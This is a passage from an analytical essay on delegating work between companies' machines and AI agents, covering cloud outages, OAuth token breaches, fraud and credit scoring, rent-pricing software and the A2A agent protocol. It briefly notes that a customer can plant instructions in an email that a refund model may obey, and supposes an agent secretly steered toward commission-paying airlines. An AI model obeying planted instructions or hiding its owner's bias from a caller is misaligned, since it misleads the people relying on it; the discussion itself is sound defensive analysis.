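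Even AWS's help desk locked out legitimate customers, although its software switched to another region as planned. Engineers had designed the software to bypass an account-information system if that system didn't respond successfully, but they hadn't planned for it to respond with invalid data, which caused the lockout.

Incomplete specification was part of the cause inside AWS. The engineers hadn't provided for one Enactor cleaning up while another was still publishing, which is a synchronization failure. Customers were affected because they depended on AWS. Their calls and contracts were correct, and having a person approve each call wouldn't have prevented the errors. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged.

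The SLA would have covered little of this. DynamoDB's own outage lasted 2 hours and 52 minutes. If every request had failed during that time, the month's availability would have been about 99.6%, which earns the 10% credit on the typical scale. Customers benefited more from the engineering that followed. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw. AWS also commits to publishing a summary after any failure this broad, and keeps the summaries online for at least five years.

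### Access that stays open

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through API calls that worked normally, so there were no failed calls to alert customers as there would be in an outage. The companies used Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for business websites, and many had connected it to their customer records at Salesforce using an OAuth token. Such a token lets one company's program access another company's account without a password or anyone logging in. Someone at the customer approved the connection once, and the token kept working without further approval.

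Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to the account where Salesloft's programmers store their code, and downloaded some of it. The attacker then got into the AWS servers that ran Drift and took the tokens of Drift's customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from at least August 8 to August 18 to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts, and searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20.

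Cloudflare (2025) published an hour-by-hour account of its own case. The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and over the next days learned how the company organized its data. The attacker also looked up Salesforce's limits on API use, which Cloudflare believes helped them avoid detection. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and then deleted the record of the job.

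Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. It found 104 API tokens for its own services in the stolen text, the kind customers paste into support requests. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. These customers had dealt only with Cloudflare, but their secrets were at risk because Cloudflare kept its support cases at Salesforce, had connected Salesforce to Drift, and had no control over how Salesloft protected the token for that connection.

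The attacker's requests had the right format and a valid token, and Salesforce's machines returned the requested data, so incomplete specification did not cause the theft. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Drift's AI played no part either, since the attacker took the tokens and didn't need to trick the chatbot. The cost formula wouldn't count the stolen support cases as an error, because every call did what it was supposed to do.

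A person watching the traffic might have asked why a website chatbot needed to copy every support case in three minutes. Companies don't need a permanent reviewer, though, because stricter limits when they first approve access would provide much of the same protection. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so a customer could have refused its token from anywhere else. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, along with giving each outside program only the access it needs. It also replaces the secrets for its own integrations every week.

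This weakens the novelty skeptic's reassurance, which still holds for the $40 charge because the amount limits the loss and a dispute can reverse it. The reassurance is much less convincing for standing access, because once someone has copied data, nobody can undo it. AI agents that work in other companies' systems also need access, often standing access, so they bring the same risk even if their judgment is excellent.

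Companies were still granting such access loosely in 2026. Klue, which sells information about competitors to sales teams, found an intruder in its systems in June. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the intruder had apparently used a credential that Klue created for a trial integration and never cancelled after abandoning the project. The intruder used the credential to add code to Klue's product that collected customers' tokens. Millward (2026) notes in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that the victims included security companies. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported attacks through connected applications at many organizations in retail, education, manufacturing and other industries.

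A potentially more serious case followed in October. ConnectWise sells a backup service to outside firms that run computer systems for smaller businesses. To copy a business's email and files, it needs permission to read and write them, which an administrator at the business grants once. A single ConnectWise credential worked in every Microsoft 365 account that had granted this permission, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). On October 15, somebody used a stolen copy of the credential to sign in to one business's account after another, a few seconds apart and in a fixed order.

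The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorized access to at least 162 accounts. It later found nearly 1,000 with sign-in attempts from the attacker's address, more than 300 of them successful. These counts aren't directly comparable with Google's figure of 700 for the Drift theft, which covers organizations that were only potentially affected, but the access was broader than in that theft. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* cites the security firm Todyl, which found that the attacker could read and write email, files and chats. In one account, a related ConnectWise application made itself an administrator and gave two other programs new credentials, valid until 2028, that cancelling ConnectWise's credential wouldn't have removed.

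Standing access determined who was exposed. The attacker also tried to enter 16 organizations in fields such as national security and trade, but failed, mostly because they had never installed the ConnectWise application, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). ConnectWise couldn't see into its customers' Microsoft accounts, so it couldn't tell which ones the attacker had entered. Each business, or the firm that looks after its computers, had to search its own records.

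ConnectWise shut the service down, leaving thousands of those outside firms without it. To restore it, they have to grant the permission again for each client, which takes 5 to 10 minutes per client, according to ConnectWise's chief technology officer in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026). A firm with 100 clients therefore needs one or two working days of approvals before the backups can run unattended again.

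## Do existing services already sell judgment?

The $40 charge requires no judgment from the payment company's program, so it is a poor precedent for handing work to an AI agent. Novelty skeptics can point to better precedents. Lenders have bought credit scores for decades, shops buy opinions on whether a payment looks fraudulent, and landlords buy rent recommendations. Programs deliver these judgments, and other programs often act on them without anyone reading them first. Companies can now also send almost any question, in plain words, to a language model that another company runs.

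| Service | What the buyer sends | What comes back | Who acts on it | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | Details of a payment | A number from 0 to 99 | The shop's rule, or the seller's default | Disputed payments and deliberate tests |
| Credit score | A loan applicant's identity | An estimate of how likely she is to repay | The lender | Unpaid loans and complaints |
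| Rent software | Leases, applications and vacancies | A daily price for each type of apartment | The landlord, or an automatic setting | Vacancies and lawsuits |
| Hosted language model | Any text | Any text | The buyer's staff or program | Checks by someone who knows what a good answer looks like |

The services lower in the table generally have more discretion. If all four really sell judgment, the novelty skeptic can argue their case without treating an agent as if it were a card terminal.

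### Fraud scores

When a customer enters her card details at the web shop, the payment company can assess the payment before contacting her bank. Stripe's service for this is Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar's models combine hundreds of factors about the payment with data from other businesses on Stripe to produce a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, which shops on some plans can have a person review. For a subscription, the models score only the first payment, so one judgment can cover years of charges.

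The specification fixes only the form of the answer. In Meyer's terms, the postcondition is that a number in the right range comes back, and Stripe's models compute that number. A score of 20 for a stolen card would still meet the specification. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* calls such a score a "summary judgment", and the shopkeeper buys one with every sale without looking at it.

The shop's own contribution is the threshold above which it refuses a payment. Suppose a genuine sale earns the shop a margin m, a fraudulent one costs it L, and the chance of fraud is p. Accepting the payment is worthwhile if

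(1 − p) · m > p · L, or p < m / (m + L)

In an invented example, a shop sells shoes for $40 that cost it $30. A fraudulent sale costs it the shoes and a $15 dispute fee, so its profit m is $10, its loss L is $45, and it should refuse any payment with more than an 18% chance of fraud. A shop that sells $40 software downloads loses only the fee, so it should accept payments up to a 73% chance. Given the same score, the shoe shop could be right to refuse a payment that the software shop should accept, so it makes sense for Stripe to sell the score and each shop to choose its own threshold.

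If Radar misses a fraud, the cardholder usually disputes the charge and the shop finds out. Wrongly blocked payments are harder to detect because a blocked payment never goes through, so nobody learns whether it was genuine. The customer may just buy her shoes elsewhere. Stripe changes the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models work, including how often they flag genuine payments. Presumably this lets through some payments that Radar would otherwise have blocked. If 1,000 of these went through and 300 proved genuine, Stripe could infer that about 30% of those blocks would have been mistakes.

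In 2023, Stripe reported that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, or 1,000 in every million. Although the figure is Stripe's own, it is a measured error rate for another company's judgment, which most employers don't have for their staff.

The shop's control over the threshold is already weakening. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* shows that Stripe is phasing out the old rule that blocked the riskiest payments. Under the replacement, described in Stripe's *Radar risk settings*, the shopkeeper chooses to maximize protection, maximize revenue or balance the two, and Stripe manages the threshold automatically. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* still explains how to set a threshold by hand, but recommends choosing a goal instead.

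A shopkeeper who chooses "maximize revenue" in an ordinary payment service engages in open delegation, though within narrow bounds. She also keeps the risk, because Stripe makes businesses "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept.

### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a private company, sells German lenders information about people's creditworthiness. It uses the past behavior of a group of people with similar characteristics to predict how likely a loan applicant is to repay. A lender can check these predictions across many loans. If it expected 2% of borrowers in a score range to default and 6% did, the scores were too generous. But as with blocked payments, the lender can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

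Bulk checks are little help to an applicant who thinks her own record is wrong. *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, began with such an applicant, known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only sends information and that its customers make the decisions.

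OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the European court to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision.

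The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It considered three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The regulation doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
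3. **The effect on the person must be significant.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

The court also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant might not be able to get an explanation from anyone. The scoring company wouldn't have to explain its method because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know the method.

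EU law therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law validly authorized the scoring, so it did not declare SCHUFA's business illegal.

Under the ruling, whether a seller's score counts as a decision depends on how the buyer uses it. If one bank rejects nearly everyone with a low score and another investigates each case and often lends anyway, the same score could be an automated decision for the first bank's applicants but not for the second's. The seller may not know how each bank uses its scores.

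People who doubt that delegation between different owners' machines is new can fairly cite the SCHUFA case as proof that courts already know how to deal with judgment bought from another company's machine. But SCHUFA also relied on the usual description of such services, that the seller advises and the buyer decides, and the court instead considered what banks actually did.

### Rent recommendations

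RealPage is the largest American provider of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that it helped competing landlords align their prices. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the allegations and the proposed settlement. RealPage denies wrongdoing and the federal case ended without a trial, so the following is the government's account of how the software worked before the settlement.

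Landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases, renewals, applications and expected vacancies. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used the data to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. Every night, the software compared the number of leases signed for each floor plan in a building, such as its one-bedroom apartments, with a forecast. If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, it recommended a new rent. It could also do so when leasing matched the forecast, if competitors' rents had changed. To calculate the size of the change, it used competitors' leases to estimate how many renters a higher rent would drive away. It never recommended a rent below a minimum calculated from comparable apartments, but it could recommend one above the corresponding maximum.

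In the morning, the property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. She could accept many recommendations at once. To reject one, she had to give a specific business reason, and if a RealPage adviser disagreed, the dispute went to her regional manager. Landlords could also switch on a feature that accepted recommendations without staff approval if the change was within set limits, by default 3% a day and 8% a week.

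RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

Those figures could overstate or understate the software's influence. On a $2,000 apartment, a rent within the widest range, 5%, could still differ from the recommendation by $100 a month, which a renter would notice. An experienced manager might also have chosen a price close to the recommendation without the software. But the acceptance rate misses some of the software's influence too. After the manager had set the rent for a floor plan, the software calculated prices for individual apartments and lease lengths, and it could again use data on competitors' upcoming vacancies. Even a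 manager who rejected every recommendation would still have charged rents that partly reflected her competitors' confidential data.

A landlord can discover some of the software's bad recommendations from its own records, because apartments stay empty when the rent is too high. But if the software raises rents by 4% at every large building in a neighborhood, renters have nowhere cheaper to go, so the buildings stay full and each landlord earns more. No landlord would find an error in its records, because the people harmed are the renters. Measured error rates make fraud scores fairly safe to buy, but they include only the harms that someone counts as errors. The renters are in the same position as the growers who lost their buyer in the supermarket example.

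Under the settlement, RealPage's software generally may no longer use confidential data from competing buildings to calculate a recommendation. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and comes from leases that have ended. The company may not obstruct landlords who reject a recommendation or reward those who accept one. Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance, and the software must be able to recommend rents as far below the market range as above it. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

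*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the judge's approval in May 2026. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*), and its lawyer presented the deal as confirmation that the changed product is legal (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the department in its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how the terms would stop RealPage from "setting common pricing rules". That is a reasonable worry, since even with restricted data, one company's software still recommends rents to many competitors.

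The states' claims against RealPage continue after the court refused to dismiss them, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026) reported on October 1. The states are also suing landlords, two of which have settled with Illinois, according to *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million on October 15, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

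The government has also given a buyer some responsibility for how the judgment it buys is produced. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, used RealPage's pricing software and agreed to a proposed settlement in July. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), if Willow Bridge uses another company's pricing software in future, it must get the vendor to certify that the software doesn't rely on competitors' confidential data. Without an adequate certification, Willow Bridge must accept a monitor.

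### What kept the discretion small

Scores and rent recommendations are narrow outputs. A fraud model can be wrong about a payment, but it can't email the customer or change the shop's prices. The buyer can therefore list every possible answer in advance and decide how to handle each one, which is why a fixed program can safely receive the result of another machine's judgment.

The services also make the same kind of judgment repeatedly. Nobody can say whether a score of 68 was right for one payment, but Stripe can count how many payments with that score turned out to be fraudulent. Engineers can check a card charge with a single test. Checking a judgment takes many past cases, which let them estimate how often it will be wrong, as long as new cases resemble the old ones and the outcomes eventually become known.

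In each case the buyer formally takes the final action, but this is the weakest of the limits, because companies buy a judgment largely to avoid making it themselves. The shopkeeper would hardly need Radar if she investigated every payment, and a bank that reassessed every applicant from scratch would get little from SCHUFA. The more useful the service is, the more the buyer's approval tends to become a default setting. That default can still matter, because the buyer can change it after a bad month, but the change doesn't help the people affected by earlier decisions.

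### Hosted language models

A hosted language model runs on its seller's computers, and customers use it through an API. The web shop might send it a customer's angry email with the instruction "decide whether she should get a refund, and write a reply". The request contains an API key, the model's name, the text and usually a limit on the length of the answer. The response contains the model's text and a count of tokens, the word fragments the seller uses to calculate the bill.

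This works like any other API call, and a success code means only that the model produced some text. But the instruction specifies only a result, so the model has to decide what the customer is really complaining about, how the shop's refund policy applies and what tone to take.

Language model APIs are the best evidence for the view that delegation between different owners' machines is already routine. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. It seems unlikely that people read most of the resulting text. Even if they do, companies clearly send enormous numbers of open-ended requests to a machine that another company runs, so businesses already buy open-ended judgment through APIs.

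The buyer can make a hosted model work much like a fraud score by restoring some of the limits that apply to scores. Many hosts let customers restrict a model's answer to a fixed format, so the shop could require the answer to be "refund", "replace" or "ask". It could then run the model on 500 old emails and compare the answers with its staff's decisions. If the model got 10 wrong, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%.

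But the shop has to do the testing that Stripe does for Radar. The host of a general-purpose model doesn't know this shop's refund policy, and it never learns which customers were lying about a broken parcel. If the host retires the model, the shop must test the replacement. The input is also less predictable than a card number, which can't contain written claims or instructions. A customer can write in her email that the shop has already approved her refund, or address an instruction to the model, and the model may act on it.

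For other questions, the model's error rate can't be measured at all. Suppose the shopkeeper asks which of her forty suppliers she should drop. She asks this once a year, the answer can't be reduced to three words without losing most of its value, and she will never find out what would have happened if she had kept the suppliers she dropped. General tests of the model give her some evidence of its ability, but not an error rate for this decision. She can read the model's reasons and judge them herself, which is sensible, but then a person is reviewing the result. If she skipped that review, she would have to trust the model as she trusts a consultant, without a consultant's reputation or liability to support that trust.

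The buyer still carries out the action, since a model that returns the word "refund" can't move any money. But if the shop's program pays out whenever the model returns that word, the shop relies on the model much as a bank relies on SCHUFA credit scores when it refuses nearly everyone with a low one.

### When a text service becomes an agent

Language models can also select actions for the shop's program to carry out. The shop can list tools in its request, such as "look up an order" and "issue a refund", with a description of each. The model may respond with a tool's name and the details to fill in, such as a $40 refund on a particular order. The shop's program carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next step. The program repeats this cycle until the model gives a final answer.

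The whole system is now an AI agent, but the host's computers still only receive and return text. The shop's program makes every refund with the shop's own key, so the shopkeeper can program it to reject any refund over $100 or to stop after twenty a day. The agent is still hers, even though another company runs the model, because she wrote its instructions and chose its tools. In much of what people call buying an AI agent, a company buys another's judgment but keeps control of the actions.

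The arrangement changes when the host's computers carry out the actions. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered tools that run on their own systems. The customer adds a tool to the request, and the host's systems search the web, run code or contact other companies' services while the model is working on its answer. This matters little for a web search, where the worst result is usually a bad answer, but much more if the shop has given the host a token to send email or change orders in the shop's accounts.

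Suppose the model misreads a complaint and cancels a customer's entire order. If the shop's program runs the tools, it receives the cancellation as a proposal, which a simple rule can block. If the host runs them without asking for approval, the shop may learn of the cancellation only from the final answer, after the warehouse has restocked the goods. The requests that set up these two arrangements can differ by a few lines. Some hosts let the shop require approval before certain actions, but a shop that wants the work to run unattended will switch that off and then depend on whatever limits it attached to the token.

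Even here, the shopkeeper wrote the instructions, and the host gains nothing either way if she refunds $40 or keeps it. In the supermarket example, the wholesaler's agent also has instructions from the wholesaler, who wants a better margin.

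## What does a request to another company's agent contain that an API call does not?

A factory in Osaka is waiting for an engineer from a machine maker in Chicago. If someone at the machine maker has already picked a flight, the machine maker's program can book the seat through an airline's API. The airline's program then has as little to decide as the payment company's program does when it charges a card. Alternatively, the machine maker's AI agent could send a travel company's agent the message "get our engineer to Osaka by Tuesday at a sensible cost".

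| | Booking a named seat | Sending the message |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler | Full name and passport number | "our engineer" |
| Journey | Flight numbers | "to Osaka" |
| Time | Departure date | "by Tuesday" |
| Price | $1,900 | "at a sensible cost" |
| Correct result | A ticket for that seat at that price, or a refusal with the reason | A trip that the machine maker would have been happy to book itself |

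A flight that leaves Chicago at noon on Monday and connects in Tokyo gets the engineer to Osaka on Tuesday evening. That may count as "by Tuesday", but if she is due at the factory at nine on Tuesday morning, she has to leave on Sunday and spend an extra night in a hotel. She could also take the train from Tokyo. The travel company's agent has to choose among these trips using the little information in the message.

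### One task from start to finish

A2A, the protocol Google launched in 2025, is a standard way to send such a message. Version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026).

An exchange starts with an agent card, a file that the travel company publishes at a fixed address on its website. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to give the agent's name, its web addresses and a list of its skills, but not the name of the company that runs it. Each skill is a description in ordinary language, often with sample requests. The working group's sample card advertises a route planner that calculates "the optimal driving route", but doesn't explain how it weighs time against distance.

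The working group calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and says they represent what an agent "is likely to succeed at". Ghumare considers the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation", because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. The travel company can add a digital signature, which proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent books good trips.

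The card also lists the kinds of credentials the agent accepts. The machine maker has to get one outside the protocol, probably by opening an account with the travel company, much as the shopkeeper signed up with her suppliers. The maker's agent then attaches it to every request.

Next, the agent sends its message. A2A messages can contain text, files, links or structured data, so the sentence about Osaka can go in unchanged. The travel company's system replies with a task, which has an ID and a state. The state is "submitted" at first and "working" once the company's agent starts looking for flights.

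If the agent lacks information, it can change the task's state to "input required" and ask. In the A2A specification's example, a client writes "Book me a flight" and the agent asks where from and where to. The travel company's agent would probably ask for the departure city, because it can't issue a ticket without one. But it may never ask when the engineer starts work, because it doesn't need to know that to issue the ticket. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask what a request means. A2A lets them do so, but an agent still has to notice that something is unclear.

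The agent can also pause to ask for permission, for example to use another service or to do something it can't undo. The machine maker's agent can then approve, object, ask a person, or pass the question back to whoever gave it the task. When many agents are involved, a request for permission can go all the way back up the chain.

When the agent finishes, it sets the state to "completed" and returns the itinerary as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. It can also end the task as "failed", or as "rejected" if it can't or won't do the work. The machine maker can ask to cancel the task, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed, and the airline may already have sold a nonrefundable ticket.

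"Completed" officially means that the task finished successfully, but the travel company's agent is the one that reports this. When an airline's API confirms a booking, the machine maker can check the ticket against the flight number, date and price it sent. The Osaka message has no written postcondition to check the itinerary against, so the engineer could arrive on Tuesday evening and the factory could lose a day even if both sides followed the protocol perfectly.

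The travel company's system even determines which messages are kept in the task's history, so the machine maker should save its own copy if it might later want to show what it asked for.

### Can a format settle what the task means?

The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* presents A2A as a companion to MCP, the standard for connecting AI models to tools. It illustrates the difference with a repair shop staffed by AI agents. A customer reports a rattling noise, and the shop's agent asks for a video. The mechanic's agent then uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and raise the car by two meters. It uses A2A to contact a supplier's agent about a part.

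The documentation describes tools as generally predictable and says that agents' behavior can be "emergent and less predictable"; Google draws a similar contrast with "rigid and deterministic" APIs. The designers are describing their own product and offer no measurements to support these claims. The repair shop example gives them little support either, because the mechanic's agent asks the supplier's agent whether it has a certain part number in stock for a 2018 Toyota Camry, which an ordinary API could answer.

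Critics object that A2A adds little to what programmers already have. *A2A Innovative Protocol or Redundant Layer?* argues that the gateways that manage traffic to a company's APIs already handle discovery, security and routing, and that MCP already standardizes calls to tools. Classmethod's *A2A and MCP* notes that both protocols use the same message format, JSON-RPC 2.0. In 2025, MCP also gained a way for tools to request missing information and an experimental way to run long tasks. The A2A Project concedes that an agent could offer some of its skills, especially well-defined ones, as tools through MCP.

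The objection is largely right about the protocol, because both tool calls and A2A messages can be used for open or closed delegation. If the travel company offers a tool called "arrange travel" with a single text field, the machine maker's agent can put the Osaka sentence into that field, and the travel company's agent behind the tool has to make the same decisions as before. An A2A message can also specify a flight, seat and price, leaving the receiver nothing to decide.

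A2A may still save work. According to *A2A vs MCP*, a program can call its own agents directly, and a common protocol becomes useful when different teams or vendors own the agents. The travel company doesn't have to build a separate connection for every customer's agent, but this is only a convenience for programmers.

If A2A is just ordinary web requests, as skeptics of its novelty argue, then an ordinary web request can carry a task that nobody has fully specified. We therefore can't tell from the familiar format whether the familiar safeguards will work.

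A2A's format guarantees that a program can tell an itinerary from a question and that it receives updates in the order they happened. The program can also request a particular structure for the answer. In one of the A2A specification's examples, a client asks for a list of its open support tickets, each with a ticket number and a description. The client can check that both fields are there, but it can't tell from the format whether the agent left out half the tickets.

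The machine maker could ask for the arrival time and total price as separate fields. Its program could then reject any trip that arrives after eight on Monday evening or costs more than $2,000. This check would have caught the Tuesday evening flight. But someone at the machine maker has to think of both limits, since A2A doesn't supply them, and a $1,950 trip would pass even if an equally good one was available for $1,500.

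### What the machine maker can't see

Ghumare explains that under A2A, the caller doesn't get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It doesn't get the owner's instructions either. If the travel company has told its agent to favor airlines that pay a commission, the machine maker sees only a plausible itinerary on one of those airlines.

Ordinary APIs hide their workings too. The machine maker doesn't know how the airline's booking program works, and doesn't need to, because it can check the ticket against its request. With the Osaka message, the hidden instructions and model partly determine which trip the engineer gets, and the customer can't easily check that part of the work.

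The machine maker may not notice when something changes, either. An agent card must include a version number, but the field's definition is only "The version of the agent", which doesn't tie the number to the model or the instructions. The travel company could replace the model overnight without changing the card. Ten good trips in the spring would then be weaker evidence about a trip in the fall than ten successful bookings through a stable API.

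The travel company's agent may also delegate parts of the job, such as passing the hotel to a booking site's agent and asking a third company's agent whether the engineer needs a visa. Ghumare writes that what the vendor's agent calls inside its own process "is exactly what A2A does not describe". The machine maker might learn about the visa company if the visa company's agent needs a permission that only the machine maker can grant. Otherwise, the machine maker has to rely on its contract with the travel company, or on the travel company choosing to tell it.

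### What the login leaves open

A credential shows the travel company which customer is calling. It often also has a scope, a broad category of permitted actions such as "book travel". A2A leaves each agent's owner to decide what a given caller may do.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on limiting what agents can do, Zhou and Zhang (2026) find a gap between A2A and MCP, which standardize logins and coarse scopes, and some research systems, which tie permission to particular operations. A "book travel" scope, for example, doesn't limit the travel company's agent to one trip for one engineer at a reasonable price.

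The machine maker can't easily fix this with a more detailed scope. As Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it chooses its steps as it learns more. Before the search begins, nobody knows whether the trip will involve a train, a visa or a second hotel. Permitting all of these probably gives the agent more authority than it needs, but if the machine maker permits only a flight, the agent may have to stop halfway.

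Zhou and Zhang also stress that permission for one step doesn't automatically cover the next. The travel company needs the engineer's passport number to book her flight, but that doesn't entitle it to send the number to the visa company's agent. A2A allows extensions that could attach such a restriction to the data, but the companies would have to agree on an extension, and the visa company's systems would have to enforce the restriction.

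Timing causes trouble too. If the factory repairs the machine itself and the machine maker cancels the trip, the hotel agent may still be working and book a room an hour later. Checking the first request carefully wouldn't prevent that.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, criticize OAuth, the system behind the tokens in the Drift theft, on related grounds. The permissions in an OAuth token don't change after the token is issued, and a chain of agents that delegate to one another needs several nested tokens. Agents can also come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, propose that each delegation carry conditions, such as an expiry time, and that each agent in a chain pass on less authority than it received. They support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on artificial data, so they haven't shown that it works between real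 companies.

SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties a user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only that operation. For the Osaka trip, the travel company's agent could search freely but would need approval to buy a particular seat at a particular price, so the purchase would again be a closed delegation. This limits the damage from a bad choice, but the machine maker has to judge whether the proposed seat is sensible, and it contacted the travel company partly to avoid doing that.

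### Who actually uses A2A?

Lists of A2A supporters provide little evidence of use, because an organization can support a protocol without ever sending a task. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, an April 2026 press release, counts more than 150 supporting organizations, but A2A had already passed 150 by July 2025, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. Google, Microsoft and AWS all let customers build or host A2A agents on their cloud platforms, which shows that the tools are available.

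Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard connection between Celia, the assistant built into its phones, and the agents inside other apps. It also reports that Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call.

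This is delegation between different owners' machines, potentially on a very large scale. But when a user tells Celia to call their brother on WeChat, Tencent's side has almost nothing to decide. The user is also holding the phone and will notice if it calls the wrong person. The foundation also says Celia can hand long-running tasks to an app's agent, which could be closer to the Osaka message, but it doesn't describe an actual case.

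The foundation, which promotes the protocol, says that companies also use A2A in supply chains and financial services, but it doesn't name them or publish the number of tasks. Google's own showcase is FoldRun, the agent that predicts protein structures. FoldRun's design partner, BicycleTx, was still evaluating it at the protocol's first anniversary in April. A2A is in use, but there is no good public evidence that companies routinely send each other tasks as open as the Osaka trip. Skeptics who doubt that agents will be cheap and reliable enough for wide adoption could still be right.

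### Deciding once

Lane's alternative would let the machine maker decide how flights are chosen, without picking each one by hand or leaving the choice to another company's agent. A model would write the integration once, and fixed code would then run it.

A model could write a program that searches an airline's API for flights arriving at least twelve hours before the engineer starts work. The program would discard anything above $2,000 or with more than one change, and book the cheapest of the rest. Someone at the machine maker would read the code, test it on a few past trips and let it run. She could see exactly what the company means by a sensible cost, and change that definition after a bad trip. The airline would receive only fully specified bookings.

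Lane recommends this for repeated, well-specified work, and would leave open-ended, one-off or ambiguous work to a model. A company that sends engineers abroad every week has mostly repeated work. It can write a rule for ordinary trips, and the program can get flight times and prices through an API. For anything unusual, such as a strike or a spare part too large for the hold, the program should stop and alert a person. If 45 of the year's 50 trips are ordinary, that person handles only five.

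A company that makes such a trip only once would save nothing this way. The approach also fails if the other company sells its agent's services but offers no API for the separate steps.

Some buyers don't know what the rule should be. A laboratory could ask a model to write a script that uses a fixed rule to choose among FoldRun's three prediction models (AlphaFold 2, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2). But someone there would have to know enough about the three to judge the rule.

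## Is asking for a result different in kind from asking for an act?

A laboratory that can't judge a rule for choosing among prediction models has to ask FoldRun for a good structure and let it choose the model. Computer scientists had a theory of such requests long before language models could carry them out. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi treat every task as an action paired with its result. The sender wants some result even when naming only the action. If the sender names only the result, the receiver has to find an action, and the sender may never learn which one it was.

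### From closed to open delegation

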